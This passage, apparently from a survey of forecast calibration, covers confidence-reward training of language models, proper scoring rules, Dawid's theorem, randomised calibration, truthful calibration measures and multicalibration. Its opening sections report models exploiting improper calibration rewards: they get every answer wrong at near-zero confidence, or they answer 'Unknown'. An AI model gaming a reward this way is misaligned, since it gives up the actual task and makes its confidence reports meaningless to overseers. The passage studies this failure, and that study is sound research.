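The second row is the RLCR reward. From there down, the Brier score and the ECE improve while accuracy falls to zero, so anyone who compared these models by calibration alone would pick the worst. The last two rewards have no bonus for right answers, and the models trained with them got everything wrong with a stated confidence of about 0. Their ECE was 0.005 rather than 0 only because Tan and colleagues converted a stated confidence of 0 to 0.5/101 before scoring.

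Doubling the Brier penalty, as in the third row, makes the average reward for stating an honest confidence p equal to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. Accuracy did fall most on hard questions. Compared with the reward for right answers only, it fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on questions with both needed paragraphs, and from 21.0% to 9.6% on questions with neither. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

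A hackable reward did not always harm accuracy. With the doubled penalty, the same model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, about the same as with the reward for right answers only (67.4%). On the harder DeepMath-103K collection, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when the collapse occurs.

The log loss becomes safe if the model cannot state extremely low confidences. When the log penalty is divided by ln 202, the condition for a bounded penalty holds for every confidence above 1/203, and the lowest confidence the models could state was 1/202. Accuracy with this reward was 41.9%, about the same as with the reward for right answers only.

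Even the RLCR reward gives a model little incentive to attempt a nearly hopeless question. A model that states its confidence honestly earns p² on average, where p is its chance of being right, so an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more than giving up. This may explain why Qwen 3 (4B) declined to answer 25% of the questions with both paragraphs missing after RLCR training, compared with 6% after training for right answers only, as judged by another language model. Its accuracy on these questions was 18.9% after RLCR training and 21.3% after training for right answers only.

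### Penalties computed from pairs of answers

Another approach keeps the calibration error as the target and gives up scoring answers one at a time. The squared ECE is an average over pairs of cases with the same forecast, as the section on estimation showed, so a batch of answers can provide an estimate of it. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed such a penalty for classifiers in 2018, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). For a batch of m cases, its square is

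(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − qᵢ)(yⱼ − qⱼ) k(qᵢ, qⱼ), with k(q, q′) = e^(−|q − q′|/0.2).

The weight k is 1 when two forecasts are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so the method needs neither exactly repeated forecasts nor bins. One right and one wrong answer, both with a confidence of 0.5, have errors of 0.5 and −0.5. The four products are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to 0, as does the ECE of the pair. In a batch of one, the only product is the answer's error multiplied by itself, so the squared MMCE is the Brier score.

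Because the weight changes smoothly, the MMCE does not jump as the ECE does. For the man who says 50.1% before wet days and 49.9% before dry ones, the MMCE is about 0.035 in the long run, while the ECE is 0.499.

The penalty can be close to zero for a model that always states its average accuracy, so it has to be combined with a loss that rewards correct predictions, such as the log loss. It is also awkward as a reward, because the value of an answer depends on the other answers in the batch. Suppose a batch has three answers with a confidence of 0.5, two of them right. The errors add up to 0.5, and the squared MMCE is 0.25/9 = 0.028. A fourth answer with the same confidence would lower it to 0 if wrong and raise it to 1/16 = 0.063 if right, so the penalty would favour the wrong answer. With a confidence of 0.5, right and wrong answers get the same Brier score whatever else is in the batch,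 so a separate bonus for right answers can favour the right one.

Tan and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Ma and colleagues that scores each answer against a smoothed measure of accuracy instead of its own outcome. The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between this measure and the confidence. Tan and colleagues note that this reward is not a proper score.

### What a proper score leaves open

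The Brier score rewards resolution as well as calibration, as Murphy's three terms show, so a lower score can come with worse calibration, as it did in the experiments on BigMath. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues designed gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which penalises near-certainty in wrong answers more heavily than RLCR does. Training with either reward led to 66.8% accuracy. The new reward led to a better Brier score than RLCR (0.143 against 0.153) but a worse ECE (0.047 against 0.024), so most of its advantage must have come from resolution. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time with the new reward and 82% with RLCR.

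Under a proper reward, a model gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability of being correct, but training does not always lead it to do so. In some runs, including one with the RLCR reward, the average confidence settled at about 0.1 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. In one response, the written analysis was entirely confident, but the stated confidence was 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues think the model had treated the scale as 0 to 10 and training reinforced the mistake. When they repeated these runs, most did not fail again.

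The training algorithm can also distort a proper score. A common algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It normally divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes how much each group counts relative to the others. Training then no longer maximises the plain average reward, for which the score is proper. Tan and colleagues removed this division because earlier work had found that it biases confidence, and Damani and colleagues left it out too.

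A model that is calibrated over many answers can still give inconsistent confidences to different answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. At most one of the answers can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. The sums for the RLCR model were close to 1 on HotpotQA, but they often exceeded 1 on other datasets because the model gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

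### Unfamiliar questions in 2026

Models trained with calibration rewards remain overconfident on questions unlike those they trained on. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to reduce this by asking the model for two numbers, a confidence a in its answer and a confidence r in its reasoning. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is a constant times (a − r)², and if it is wrong, a constant times r². Here are their results from October 2026 for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on six mathematics collections and six others:

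| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy on other questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.6% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Reward for right answers only | 66.6% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.23 | 0.17 |

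Training only for right answers made the original model's calibration much worse on other questions, and RL-ARC had the lowest ECE on both kinds of question. Lee and Lee attribute RL-ARC's result to its use of reasoning confidence.

The extra penalty also makes the reward improper. The model loses least on the new terms by setting r below a, and then also gains by lowering a. If both constants were 1 and an answer had a 70% chance of being right, an answer confidence of about 0.58 would earn the highest average reward. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps an overconfident model and would hurt one that is not.

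All of these figures are for small open models, and Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model exploits a reward depends partly on its size. Results for the leading models could therefore differ in either direction. Forecasting systems built on larger models provide some indirect evidence. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedged towards 50% on questions about future events, the opposite of the overconfidence in these experiments, while Cassi found the models it used broadly well calibrated.

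## A forecaster who is calibrated without knowing anything

Dawid's 1982 theorem says that a coherent forecaster (one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability) must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, even if his record so far is terrible. His forecast q is the chance of rain given everything he knows that evening, including his earlier errors, so by his own probabilities the next error, y − q, is zero on average. The total error then behaves like the winnings from a series of fair bets, which typically grow much more slowly than the number of bets. After n days, the average error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). After 10,000 days, the chance of an average error above 0.02, by his own probabilities, is less than one in a thousand, and in the limit it is zero. The same holds for the days on which he said 30%, because he knows in the evening whether tomorrow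 belongs to that group.

Suppose that every evening he also names a temperature that tomorrow's maximum is as likely as not to exceed, and that over many days 80% of the maxima exceed it. Anyone else would tell him to raise his figures. But under his own probabilities each day was an independent toss of a fair coin, so he has to regard the record as a fluke and carry on as before. Dawid concluded that he should correct his forecasts anyway, as people would modify a diagnostic program whose predictions had stopped matching reality, but that doing so is incoherent. The theorem also conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that could happen, because a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to his own miscalibration.

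In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but found it less troubling. He argued that a coherent forecaster would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible future observation and discovery, which nobody can do. If somebody could, it would not be strange for him to expect that in the infinitely distant future he would learn everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. The theorem is also a claim about a limit, so no finite record can contradict it.

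The certainty also depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems showing that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if she knows all earlier outcomes, but not in general if she doesn't. Suppose she thinks a bent coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and considers both equally likely. If she has to forecast 100 tosses in advance, she gives each a 50% chance of heads, although she is nearly sure heads will not come up half the time. If she sees each toss before forecasting the next, her forecasts soon move towards 20% or 80%.

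### Weather that defies the forecast

Dawid had wondered whether a coherent forecaster's probabilities could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, and thought it doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that they could not by imagining weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 0.5, the chance of rain is x + 0.5; otherwise it is 1 − x. Under this rule, no forecast equals the actual chance of rain. For example, a forecast of 30% brings an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 90% brings a 10% chance.

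Dawid's comment on Oakes's paper describes a simpler, imaginary adversary who decides the weather after hearing the forecast. He makes it rain exactly when the forecast q is below 0.5. The gap between q and the frequency of rain is then 1 − q for forecasts below 0.5 and q for the rest. Every gap is at least 0.5, so the ECE is at least 0.5 for any forecaster, however much he knows. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 and add a gambler who bets at the forecaster's own odds. With the adversary's help, the gambler doubles his money every day, so one dollar becomes more than a thousand in ten days.

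Real weather does not respond to forecasts. The adversary is useful because a method that works against him works on any sequence of weather, without any assumptions about what produces it.

### Drawing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster randomize. The adversary still knows the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but he has to choose the weather before a random draw determines the forecast. The forecaster can then be calibrated on any sequence. Carvajal (2009), in *Statistical Calibration*, gives a short version of a method that Foster published in 1999.

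The forecaster divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal ranges and forecasts only their midpoints, 0.05, 0.15, up to 0.95. For each midpoint, the forecaster counts the days on which it was used and how many of those days were rainy. Every evening, the forecaster looks for a midpoint whose observed frequency of rain lies inside its own range, counting an unused midpoint as fitting, and uses it if there is one.

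The adversary can defeat this by making it rain after low forecasts and stay dry after high ones, until no forecast's observed frequency of rain falls within its range. The range for 0.05 starts at 0, so its frequency must be too high, and the frequency for 0.95 must be too low because its range ends at 1. So there must be two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the upper one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random.

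Suppose that the neighbours are 0.45 and 0.55, whose ranges meet at 0.5. It rained on 12 of the 20 days with a forecast of 0.45, which is 2 more than half. It rained on 16 of the 40 days with a forecast of 0.55, which is 4 fewer than half. The method makes the chance of drawing each forecast proportional to the other one's error, so it draws 0.45 with probability 4/6 and 0.55 with probability 2/6. The table follows the sum of the squared errors, which is now 2² + 4² = 20:

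| Forecast drawn | Probability | Sum if it rains | Sum if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2/3 | 2.5² + 4² = 22.25 | 1.5² + 4² = 18.25 |
| 0.55 | 1/3 | 2² + 3.5² = 16.25 | 2² + 4.5² = 24.25 |
| Average | | 20.25 | 20.25 |

Rain makes the error worse if the draw is 0.45 and better if it is 0.55, and dry weather does the opposite. The forecaster draws the two numbers with probabilities that balance these effects, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing rain or dry weather, even though he knows those probabilities.

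In general, the sum of squares grows by at most 1 a day on average, so after T days it is at most about T. If there are M possible forecasts, their errors then add up to at most √(MT) days, or √(M/T) per day. A frequency inside its range can still differ from the midpoint by 1/(2M), so the average ECE is at most

√(M/T) + 1/(2M).

The limit is lowest when M is the cube root of T, where it equals 1.5 divided by that cube root. This gives 0.15 after 1,000 days with 10 possible forecasts, and 0.015 after a million days with 100. For a fixed set of forecasts, the first term falls as 1/√T, and Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that no randomised method can improve on this rate in general.

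Carvajal stresses that the method learns nothing about the future from the past. It only makes up for its own earlier errors.

### What a passed test is worth

Such a forecaster is calibrated but usually uninformative. If it rains each day with an independent chance of 30%, rain follows any forecast about 30% of the time, so to be calibrated he must end up forecasting about 30%, the base rate, which he did not know at the start.

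An examiner could also test calibration separately on odd days, or on days after rain. According to *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a randomising forecaster can pass any list of such checks, even an endless one, if the checks are fixed in advance and use only past weather. He still knows no meteorology, but he has to pick up every pattern that the examiner checks. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, for example, passing the check on odd days means forecasting close to 100% on them.

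Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and rarely fails someone who states the true probabilities. For every such test, there is a way of choosing forecasts at random that passes with the same high probability whatever the weather. In the simplest case, the test lasts one day. If the true chance of rain is 50%, someone who says 50% must nearly always pass, whether or not it rains, so anyone can pass by saying 50%.

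For longer tests, suppose the adversary had to announce first how he would choose the weather, including the odds of any random draws. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of rain each day, state it, and pass the test. By the minimax theorem, in a game between two opponents with strictly opposed interests, it makes no difference who has to announce his odds first, provided both may randomise. So a forecaster who knows only the test also has a random method that works when he announces his odds first and the adversary responds.

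Each way round the theorem gives up one of its conditions:

- A test can use what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that tests which an ignorant forecaster cannot pass do exist, but that they have to use predictions of this kind.
- A test can require an infeasible amount of computing. Lance Fortnow and Vohra described one that reads the weather as a code for a number followed by its factors, and fails anyone who did not give a high probability to a correct factorisation when one appears. To pass it without knowledge, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, for which no efficient method is known.
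- An examiner can compare several forecasters. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed testing whether each is calibrated on the days when another gives a particular forecast. The man who always says 50% fails this test beside a crystal ball, because it rains on all the days when the crystal ball says 100%.

Calibration itself takes little computation, since the method above keeps only a few running counts. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of expertise if the forecaster knew he would be judged on it and cared about the result. Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead, because it also measures how well they sort the days. A poor calibration record still counts against a forecaster, unless the events depend on his forecasts, as the adversary's weather does.

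### When honesty makes the measured error worse

A forecaster who does know something faces a different temptation. Suppose that he said 0.5 yesterday and it rained, and that he knows the chance of rain today is 0.6. Tomorrow an examiner will calculate the ECE of the two forecasts. If he says 0.6, each forecast forms its own group, with a gap of |q − y|. Yesterday's gap is 0.5. Today's is 0.4 if it rains and 0.6 if it stays dry, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The expected ECE is (0.5 + 0.48)/2 = 0.49.

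If he says 0.5 again, both days are in one group. The observed frequency is 1 if it rains, for a gap of 0.5, and 0.5 if it stays dry, for a gap of 0. His expected error is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is more than a third lower than if he had used what he knows.

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Seidenfeld argued that a calibration score over a short run is improper, because it gives the forecaster a reason to set aside his specific evidence and forecast the more predictable frequency of a larger group. He also argued that long-run calibration is no better for choosing between coherent forecasters, since each is already sure of being calibrated.

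If the forecasts vary continuously, more data does not remove the temptation to give every case the same forecast. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* considers cases whose true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states these chances exactly never repeats a number, so his measured ECE averages 0.48. Someone who says 0.5 for all of 1,000 cases gets about 0.013, and someone who always says 0.51, which is slightly miscalibrated, gets about 0.015. Using bins or a continuous measure reduces the penalty for honesty but does not remove it. For the ECE, the binned ECE, the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration, replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

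### Measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chances gets the lowest expected error, at least approximately, by stating them. They also require the error to shrink towards zero as the data grow for a calibrated forecaster (completeness) but not for a miscalibrated one (soundness). The Brier score is truthful but not complete, since someone who correctly says 50% for every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25 however many tosses there are.

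"Truthfulness of Calibration Measures" found that the existing measures it examined were all far from truthful. In its example, days come in blocks of three. A fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the frequency of rain after his 50% forecasts will typically be a few points away from 50%, which gives an ECE of about 0.013. A schemer also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, he says 50% again on the second day, which he knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, he says 50% on the third day, which he knows will be wet. Rain then follows exactly half of his 50% forecasts, so his ECE is zero. His Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

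Their remedy is to pick each day with probability one half, calculate the smooth calibration error on the chosen days only, and average over all possible choices. The schemer can no longer be sure that a day and its correction will both count. In the example, the uncertainty about the coin gives the honest forecaster's total error a variance of 1/8 per block. The schemer removes that uncertainty, but he has two days per block with an error of 0.5 or −0.5, and the random choice of days gives each a variance of 1/16. His total is also 1/8, so the scheme gains him practically nothing. On any sequence, honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. A deterministic method can also keep the average error small against the adversary under this measure, whereas keeping the ECE small requires randomising.

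The averaged two-bin error of 2025, from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, rewards honesty exactly, provided that the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. One picks a cut point at random between 0 and 1 and puts the forecasts below it in one bin and the rest in the other. In each bin one adds up the errors q − y and squares the sum. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all cut points. If the true chances are p, the expected square for one bin is

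(Σ(q − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

The second term is due to chance. Summed over both bins, it counts every case once, so it does not depend on where the cut falls or what the forecasts are. The forecaster can influence only the first term, which is zero if he is honest. The usual squared ECE divides each bin's square by the number of cases in the bin, so every additional bin adds a penalty for chance. A forecaster can avoid these added penalties by putting all his forecasts in one bin.

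Suppose two days have true chances of 0.5 and 0.6, and both are forecast in advance. Honest forecasts have an expected two-bin error of (0.25 + 0.24)/4 = 0.1225, and forecasting 0.5 for both days raises it to 0.125. With the ordinary ECE, forecasting 0.5 for both days lowers the expected error from 0.49 to 0.25.

The guarantee fails if the forecaster sees the first outcome before making the second forecast. After a forecast of 0.5 and a wet day, an honest second forecast again has an expected two-bin error of 0.1225. Repeating 0.5 raises the error to 0.15, but a forecast of 0.825 lowers it to 0.097. The first forecast was too low, so a second one that is too high partly cancels the error whenever the cut puts them in the same bin.

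No formula can close this gap completely. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (August 2026), Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved that no measure for forecasts made one after another can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even if the outcomes are independent. Dewasurendra independently reached related results in two manuscripts. Suppose that rain depends on a fair coin for n days and is then certain for n days. If all the coin days are dry, which has probability 1 in 2ⁿ, an honest forecaster has n forecasts of 50% without any rain, followed by n correct forecasts of 100%, and looks badly miscalibrated. If he instead keeps saying 50% on the wet days, rain follows exactly half of his forecasts. A measure that distinguishes good calibration from bad and ignores the order of the days must give a better score to the second record.

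For measures that do depend on the order, the proof turns a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one by changing one day at a time. The expected error is higher at the end than at the start, so it must rise at some step. On the day changed in that step, a forecaster with a certain history can lower the expected error by lying.

The unavoidable gain from lying can be tiny, because the history in which lying helps may be extremely rare. For 20 forecasts, their lower limit on the gain is about one five-millionth of the difference between the measure's expected errors for the calibrated and the miscalibrated record. They also construct measures that are very nearly truthful. One is the smooth calibration error minus an allowance for chance, with negative values set to zero, plus a small multiple of the Brier score. As the sequence gets longer, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error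 to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 very quickly. With a million forecasts and an allowance of 0.03, their formula gives a ratio within two ten-millionths of 1, but the calibration part of the measure is then zero for any smooth calibration error below 0.03.

Truthfulness can also conflict with protecting the people who act on the forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) proved that if a complete measure limits what every listener can lose by trusting the forecasts, honesty is far from the best strategy on some sequences. The conflict comes from listeners whose decision flips at an exact threshold, and it largely disappears if the true chances vary a little at random, so that they seldom fall exactly on a threshold. Qiao and Zhao's own measure computes the total error of all forecasts up to a cutoff and takes the largest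 total over all cutoffs, again on a random half of the days. It limits every listener's loss, and when the true chances vary in this way, honesty comes close to the best possible result.

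## One person's risk of dying within a year

Truthful measures of calibration reward a forecaster for stating the true chance of each event, which assumes that each event has one. Dawid examines that assumption by asking for "the risk" that a man, Sam, will die in the next 12 months. There is plenty of data on other people's deaths, but Sam will have only one outcome.

Here are invented figures for 2,000 people, with death rates far above real ones to keep the arithmetic simple:

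| Group | People | Deaths within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old smokers | 500 | 225 | 45% |
| Old non-smokers | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| Young smokers | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| Young non-smokers | 500 | 25 | 5% |

Sam is an old non-smoker. Suppose one forecaster knows only people's ages. Of the 1,000 old people, 300 died, and of the 1,000 young people, 100 died, so her age score is 30% for the old and 10% for the young. Another forecaster knows only who smokes. Of the 1,000 smokers, 300 died, and of the 1,000 non-smokers, 100 died, so his smoking score is 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers.

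The age score gives Sam a 30% risk and the smoking score gives him 10%. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and both have a Brier score of 0.15, so neither measure favors one over the other. Someone with the full table would put his risk at 15%.

### The reference class problem

Sam belongs to many groups, and the frequency of death differs between them. The data give a frequency for each group but do not determine which group is the right one for Sam. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class.

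Using the most detailed group does not settle Sam's risk, because there is no clear point at which to stop adding detail. The full table has a better Brier score, 0.1375, than either of the simpler scores, but it could be divided further. Suppose that 50 of the 500 old non-smokers have diabetes and that 20 of those 50 die. Sam's risk is then 40% if he has diabetes and 12% if he does not. Eleven yes-or-no facts about each person make 2,048 possible combinations, more than the number of people in the data. As facts were added, Sam would soon be alone in his group, and its death rate would be 0% or 100%.

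Dawid considers whether the frequency might settle at some value, which he calls the "deep" risk, as one adds information. He sees no clear reason why it should and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the matching group shrinks with each added fact. Even a coin toss might be predictable given enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the table. He suspects that nobody who speaks of the chance of heads has that much detail in mind, but admits that this leaves the right amount of detail vague.

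Combining the two simple scores does not determine the death rate for people of Sam's age and smoking habits either. Half of non-smokers are old, and 10% of all non-smokers die, so at most 20% of old non-smokers can die. The age score's 30% is therefore too high for this group, although the age score is perfectly calibrated. Any rate from 0% to 20% is compatible with both scores.

People often take a group's frequency as their own risk without realizing it. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid apparently traced the number to a genetic testing company's website, which said that people with a mutation in either of two genes had risks of "up to 87%" by age 70.

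Whether it is sound to use the group's 15% for Sam depends on what else one knows about him. If an insurer knows only his age and smoking habits, it has no reason to treat him differently from the other old non-smokers, and 15% is the sensible number. Statisticians call this judgement exchangeability. The 500 people can differ, as long as the insurer cannot tell them apart in any relevant way. Sam's doctor can tell them apart, so 15% may be the wrong number for her to use.

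### Dawid's four levels

Dawid then turns the question round. Suppose that a forecaster has somehow given every person a probability. How far can the frequencies in groups show that these probabilities are wrong? He describes four tests, each stricter than the one before. They compare the average forecast with the frequency of the event, but in different sets of people. Here is how the age score does:

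| Level | People compared | Average forecast | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Everybody | 20% | 20% |
| By forecast value | Those with a forecast of 30% | 30% | 30% |
| By chosen subsets | Every second name in an alphabetical list | about 20% | about 20% |
| By all subsets that the information allows | For example, all smokers | 20% | 30% |

The third level allows any selection of cases that ignores both the outcomes and the information about each case. The man who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain in the town with alternating weather fails at this level, because the odd days were all wet. The age score passes, because smokers are spread evenly through the alphabet and selecting people by name does not single them out.

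At the fourth level, the examiner may use all the information that the forecaster was supposed to use, and nothing else. The age score fails if that information includes smoking, but passes if it includes only age, because the examiner then cannot pick out the smokers. Whether a set of forecasts passes therefore always depends on that information. Dawid calls forecasts valid if they use only that information and pass every test that it allows.

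If two forecasters have the same information about an endless sequence of people and both make valid forecasts, their forecasts must converge as the sequence goes on. Suppose there were infinitely many people for whom the first forecaster's probability was at least 5 points higher than the second's. Both forecasts come from the shared information, so an examiner with that information could pick out exactly these people. Their death rate would then have to match both forecasters' averages, which is impossible because the averages differ by at least 5 points. So there can be only finitely many such people. The same argument works for any gap, however small, and whichever forecaster is higher.

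### Why this fixes no value for Sam

The agreement holds only in the long run. Changing the forecasts for a finite number of people does not affect any long-run average, so if everybody's record is different, a forecaster could change Sam's number from 15% to 90% and the forecasts would still be valid. The forecaster can't do this when the information is so coarse that many people share the same record. If the records contain only age and smoking status, every old non-smoker must get the same forecast, and 15% is the only valid forecast. That value is set for the group, and Sam gets it because he belongs to the group.

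More information also changes which forecasts are valid. The age score's 30% is the average of 45% for old smokers and 15% for old non-smokers, and it is valid for somebody who knows only ages. Dawid shows that this holds generally, with forecasts based on more information averaging out to those based on less. So a forecast of 15% can be valid even if everything is determined in advance. Someone who knew all the causes would give every person 0% or 100%, and these forecasts would average 15% among the old non-smokers.

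The theorem also gives no method for finding valid forecasts. Oakes used an example in which the weather goes against the forecast to show that no method can produce valid forecasts for every possible sequence of outcomes. The theorem depends on arranging the cases in a single sequence, and different arrangements may require conflicting forecasts.

### Many overlapping groups at once

Dawid's fourth level involves infinitely many subsets, so nobody can check it with finite data. In 2018 Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues proposed a practical version called multicalibration. It requires forecasts to be calibrated, at each forecast value, within every group in a large but limited collection chosen in advance. The groups may overlap.

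If the groups are old people, young people, smokers and non-smokers, the age score fails multicalibration because the smokers with a forecast of 30% are the old ones, and 45% of them die. Matching the average in each group would be a weaker requirement. Forecasts of 40% for old smokers, 20% for old non-smokers, 20% for young smokers and 0% for young non-smokers have the right average in all four groups, although all four forecasts are wrong. They fail multicalibration because 45% of the old people with a forecast of 40% die. If forecasts depend only on age and smoking, only those in the full table pass.

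The method for producing such forecasts repairs one error at a time. One looks for a group in which the average forecast differs from the frequency and adds the difference to every forecast in that group. If the group is a share μ of the population and the difference is Δ, the Brier score falls by exactly

μ × Δ².

Raising the age score from 30% to 45% for old smokers, for example, lowers its Brier score by 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.0056. Since the Brier score cannot fall below zero, only a limited number of large corrections are possible.

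Multicalibrated forecasters can still disagree about individuals. Suppose half of the old non-smokers have high blood pressure, and 25% of them die, against 5% of the rest. Suppose a different but overlapping half have a family history of heart disease, and their death rate is also 25%, against 5% for the rest. For old non-smokers, one forecaster uses blood pressure and another uses family history. Both use the full table for everyone else. Both are calibrated among the old, the young, the smokers and the non-smokers. If Sam has high blood pressure but no family history, the first forecaster gives him a 25% risk and the second gives him 5%.

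### Reconciling two forecasters

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that such a disagreement is useful evidence. Among the people for whom one forecast is higher than the other by more than some tolerance, the two average forecasts also differ by more than that tolerance. The group's actual death rate must therefore be more than half the tolerance away from at least one of the averages. If the group is large enough, data can show which forecaster is wrong about this group, and the repair described above improves that forecaster's predictions.

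The procedure repeats this until the forecasters agree, within the tolerance, on nearly everyone. Each step compares two groups, the people for whom the first forecast is higher and those for whom the second is higher. It then corrects one forecaster's predictions for one group, choosing the pair with the largest μ × Δ².

With a tolerance of 2 points, the age and smoking scores disagree about half of the population. The largest errors are the age score's 30% for old non-smokers and the smoking score's 30% for young smokers, which are both 15 points too high. After repairing those, the scores still differ by 5 points in both groups, and two smaller repairs remove the difference:

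| Group | Deaths | Age score before | Smoking score before | Both scores after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old smokers | 45% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Old non-smokers | 15% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Young smokers | 15% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Young non-smokers | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both forecasters now give Sam 15%, and each one's Brier score has fallen from 0.150 to 0.144. But they also agree on 30% for old smokers, of whom 45% die, because the procedure only corrects forecasts on which they differ. Roth and colleagues stress that they can guarantee agreement but not truth. In this example the forecasts also lose their calibration, since 45% of the people now given 30% die. Ordinary recalibration would fix this by changing 30% to 45% and 10% to 5%, which gives the full table.

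The procedure needs data that neither forecaster has used. Getting the two forecasts to agree on all but a share α of the population takes roughly 1/α² times as much data as measuring the death rate in one group of that size. For α = 5%, that is about 400 times as much, ignoring constants and logarithms. The amount doesn't depend on how complicated the forecasting models are.

Roth and colleagues discuss an objection about a man called Kasey. Suppose that two models now agree within 1 point on 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%, so the guarantee doesn't help him. They reply that few people are in his position, so it is practical for society to send their cases to a panel of experts or to use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. This may get Kasey a more careful decision, but it does not establish what his risk is. The guarantee also allows the disagreements to be concentrated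 in one kind of person. The two models' average forecasts can differ by at most 3 points for a group that makes up half of the population, but by any amount for a group that makes up 1%, such as people with a rare disease.

### Why nobody can verify a forecast for each person

Individual calibration is a stronger requirement. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) studies it for numerical outcomes, such as how many years Sam will live, where a forecast is a whole distribution. Each person's lifetime must have a 10% chance of falling below the 10% point of their own forecast, a 50% chance of falling below the 50% point, and so on. A deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same person, can achieve this only by stating each person's true distribution.

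They proved that no test on finite data can verify this. The proof uses the same device as Chatterjee and Barber's trillion-case list. It considers worlds in which each person's lifetime was drawn once from their distribution and then fixed. If Sam's lifetime is fixed at exactly 11.3 more years, any forecast that spreads the probability over many years is badly wrong for him, and the same is true for everyone else. Averaged over all such worlds, a test on a sample without repeats passes the forecaster as often as it does in the original world. So in at least one fixed world, the test passes the forecaster at least that often, even though the forecasts there are wrong for everyone.

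The result also rules out any learning method that guarantees individual calibration, since the guarantee would serve as a test. Calibration in every large group, including groups that an opponent picks afterwards, is also impossible to verify. If outcomes are already determined, the opponent could pick the people who outlive the median survival time in their forecasts. Multicalibration avoids this problem because its groups are specified in advance.

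Yes-or-no outcomes such as Sam's death within a year present the same obstacle, because no two patients are identical (Zhao and Ermon, 2021, *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*).

### What randomising buys and what it costs

The impossibility proof applies only to deterministic forecasters. A randomised forecaster first draws a number r between 0 and 1, then tries to give Sam a distribution in which his actual lifetime falls at the point r. If r is 0.1, for example, his lifetime should fall at the 10% point. If the forecaster succeeds, Sam's lifetime will fall below the 10% point in 10% of repeated draws, and the same holds for every other percentage. One outcome per person is enough to test this, because the randomness comes from the forecaster's draw, not from Sam's life.

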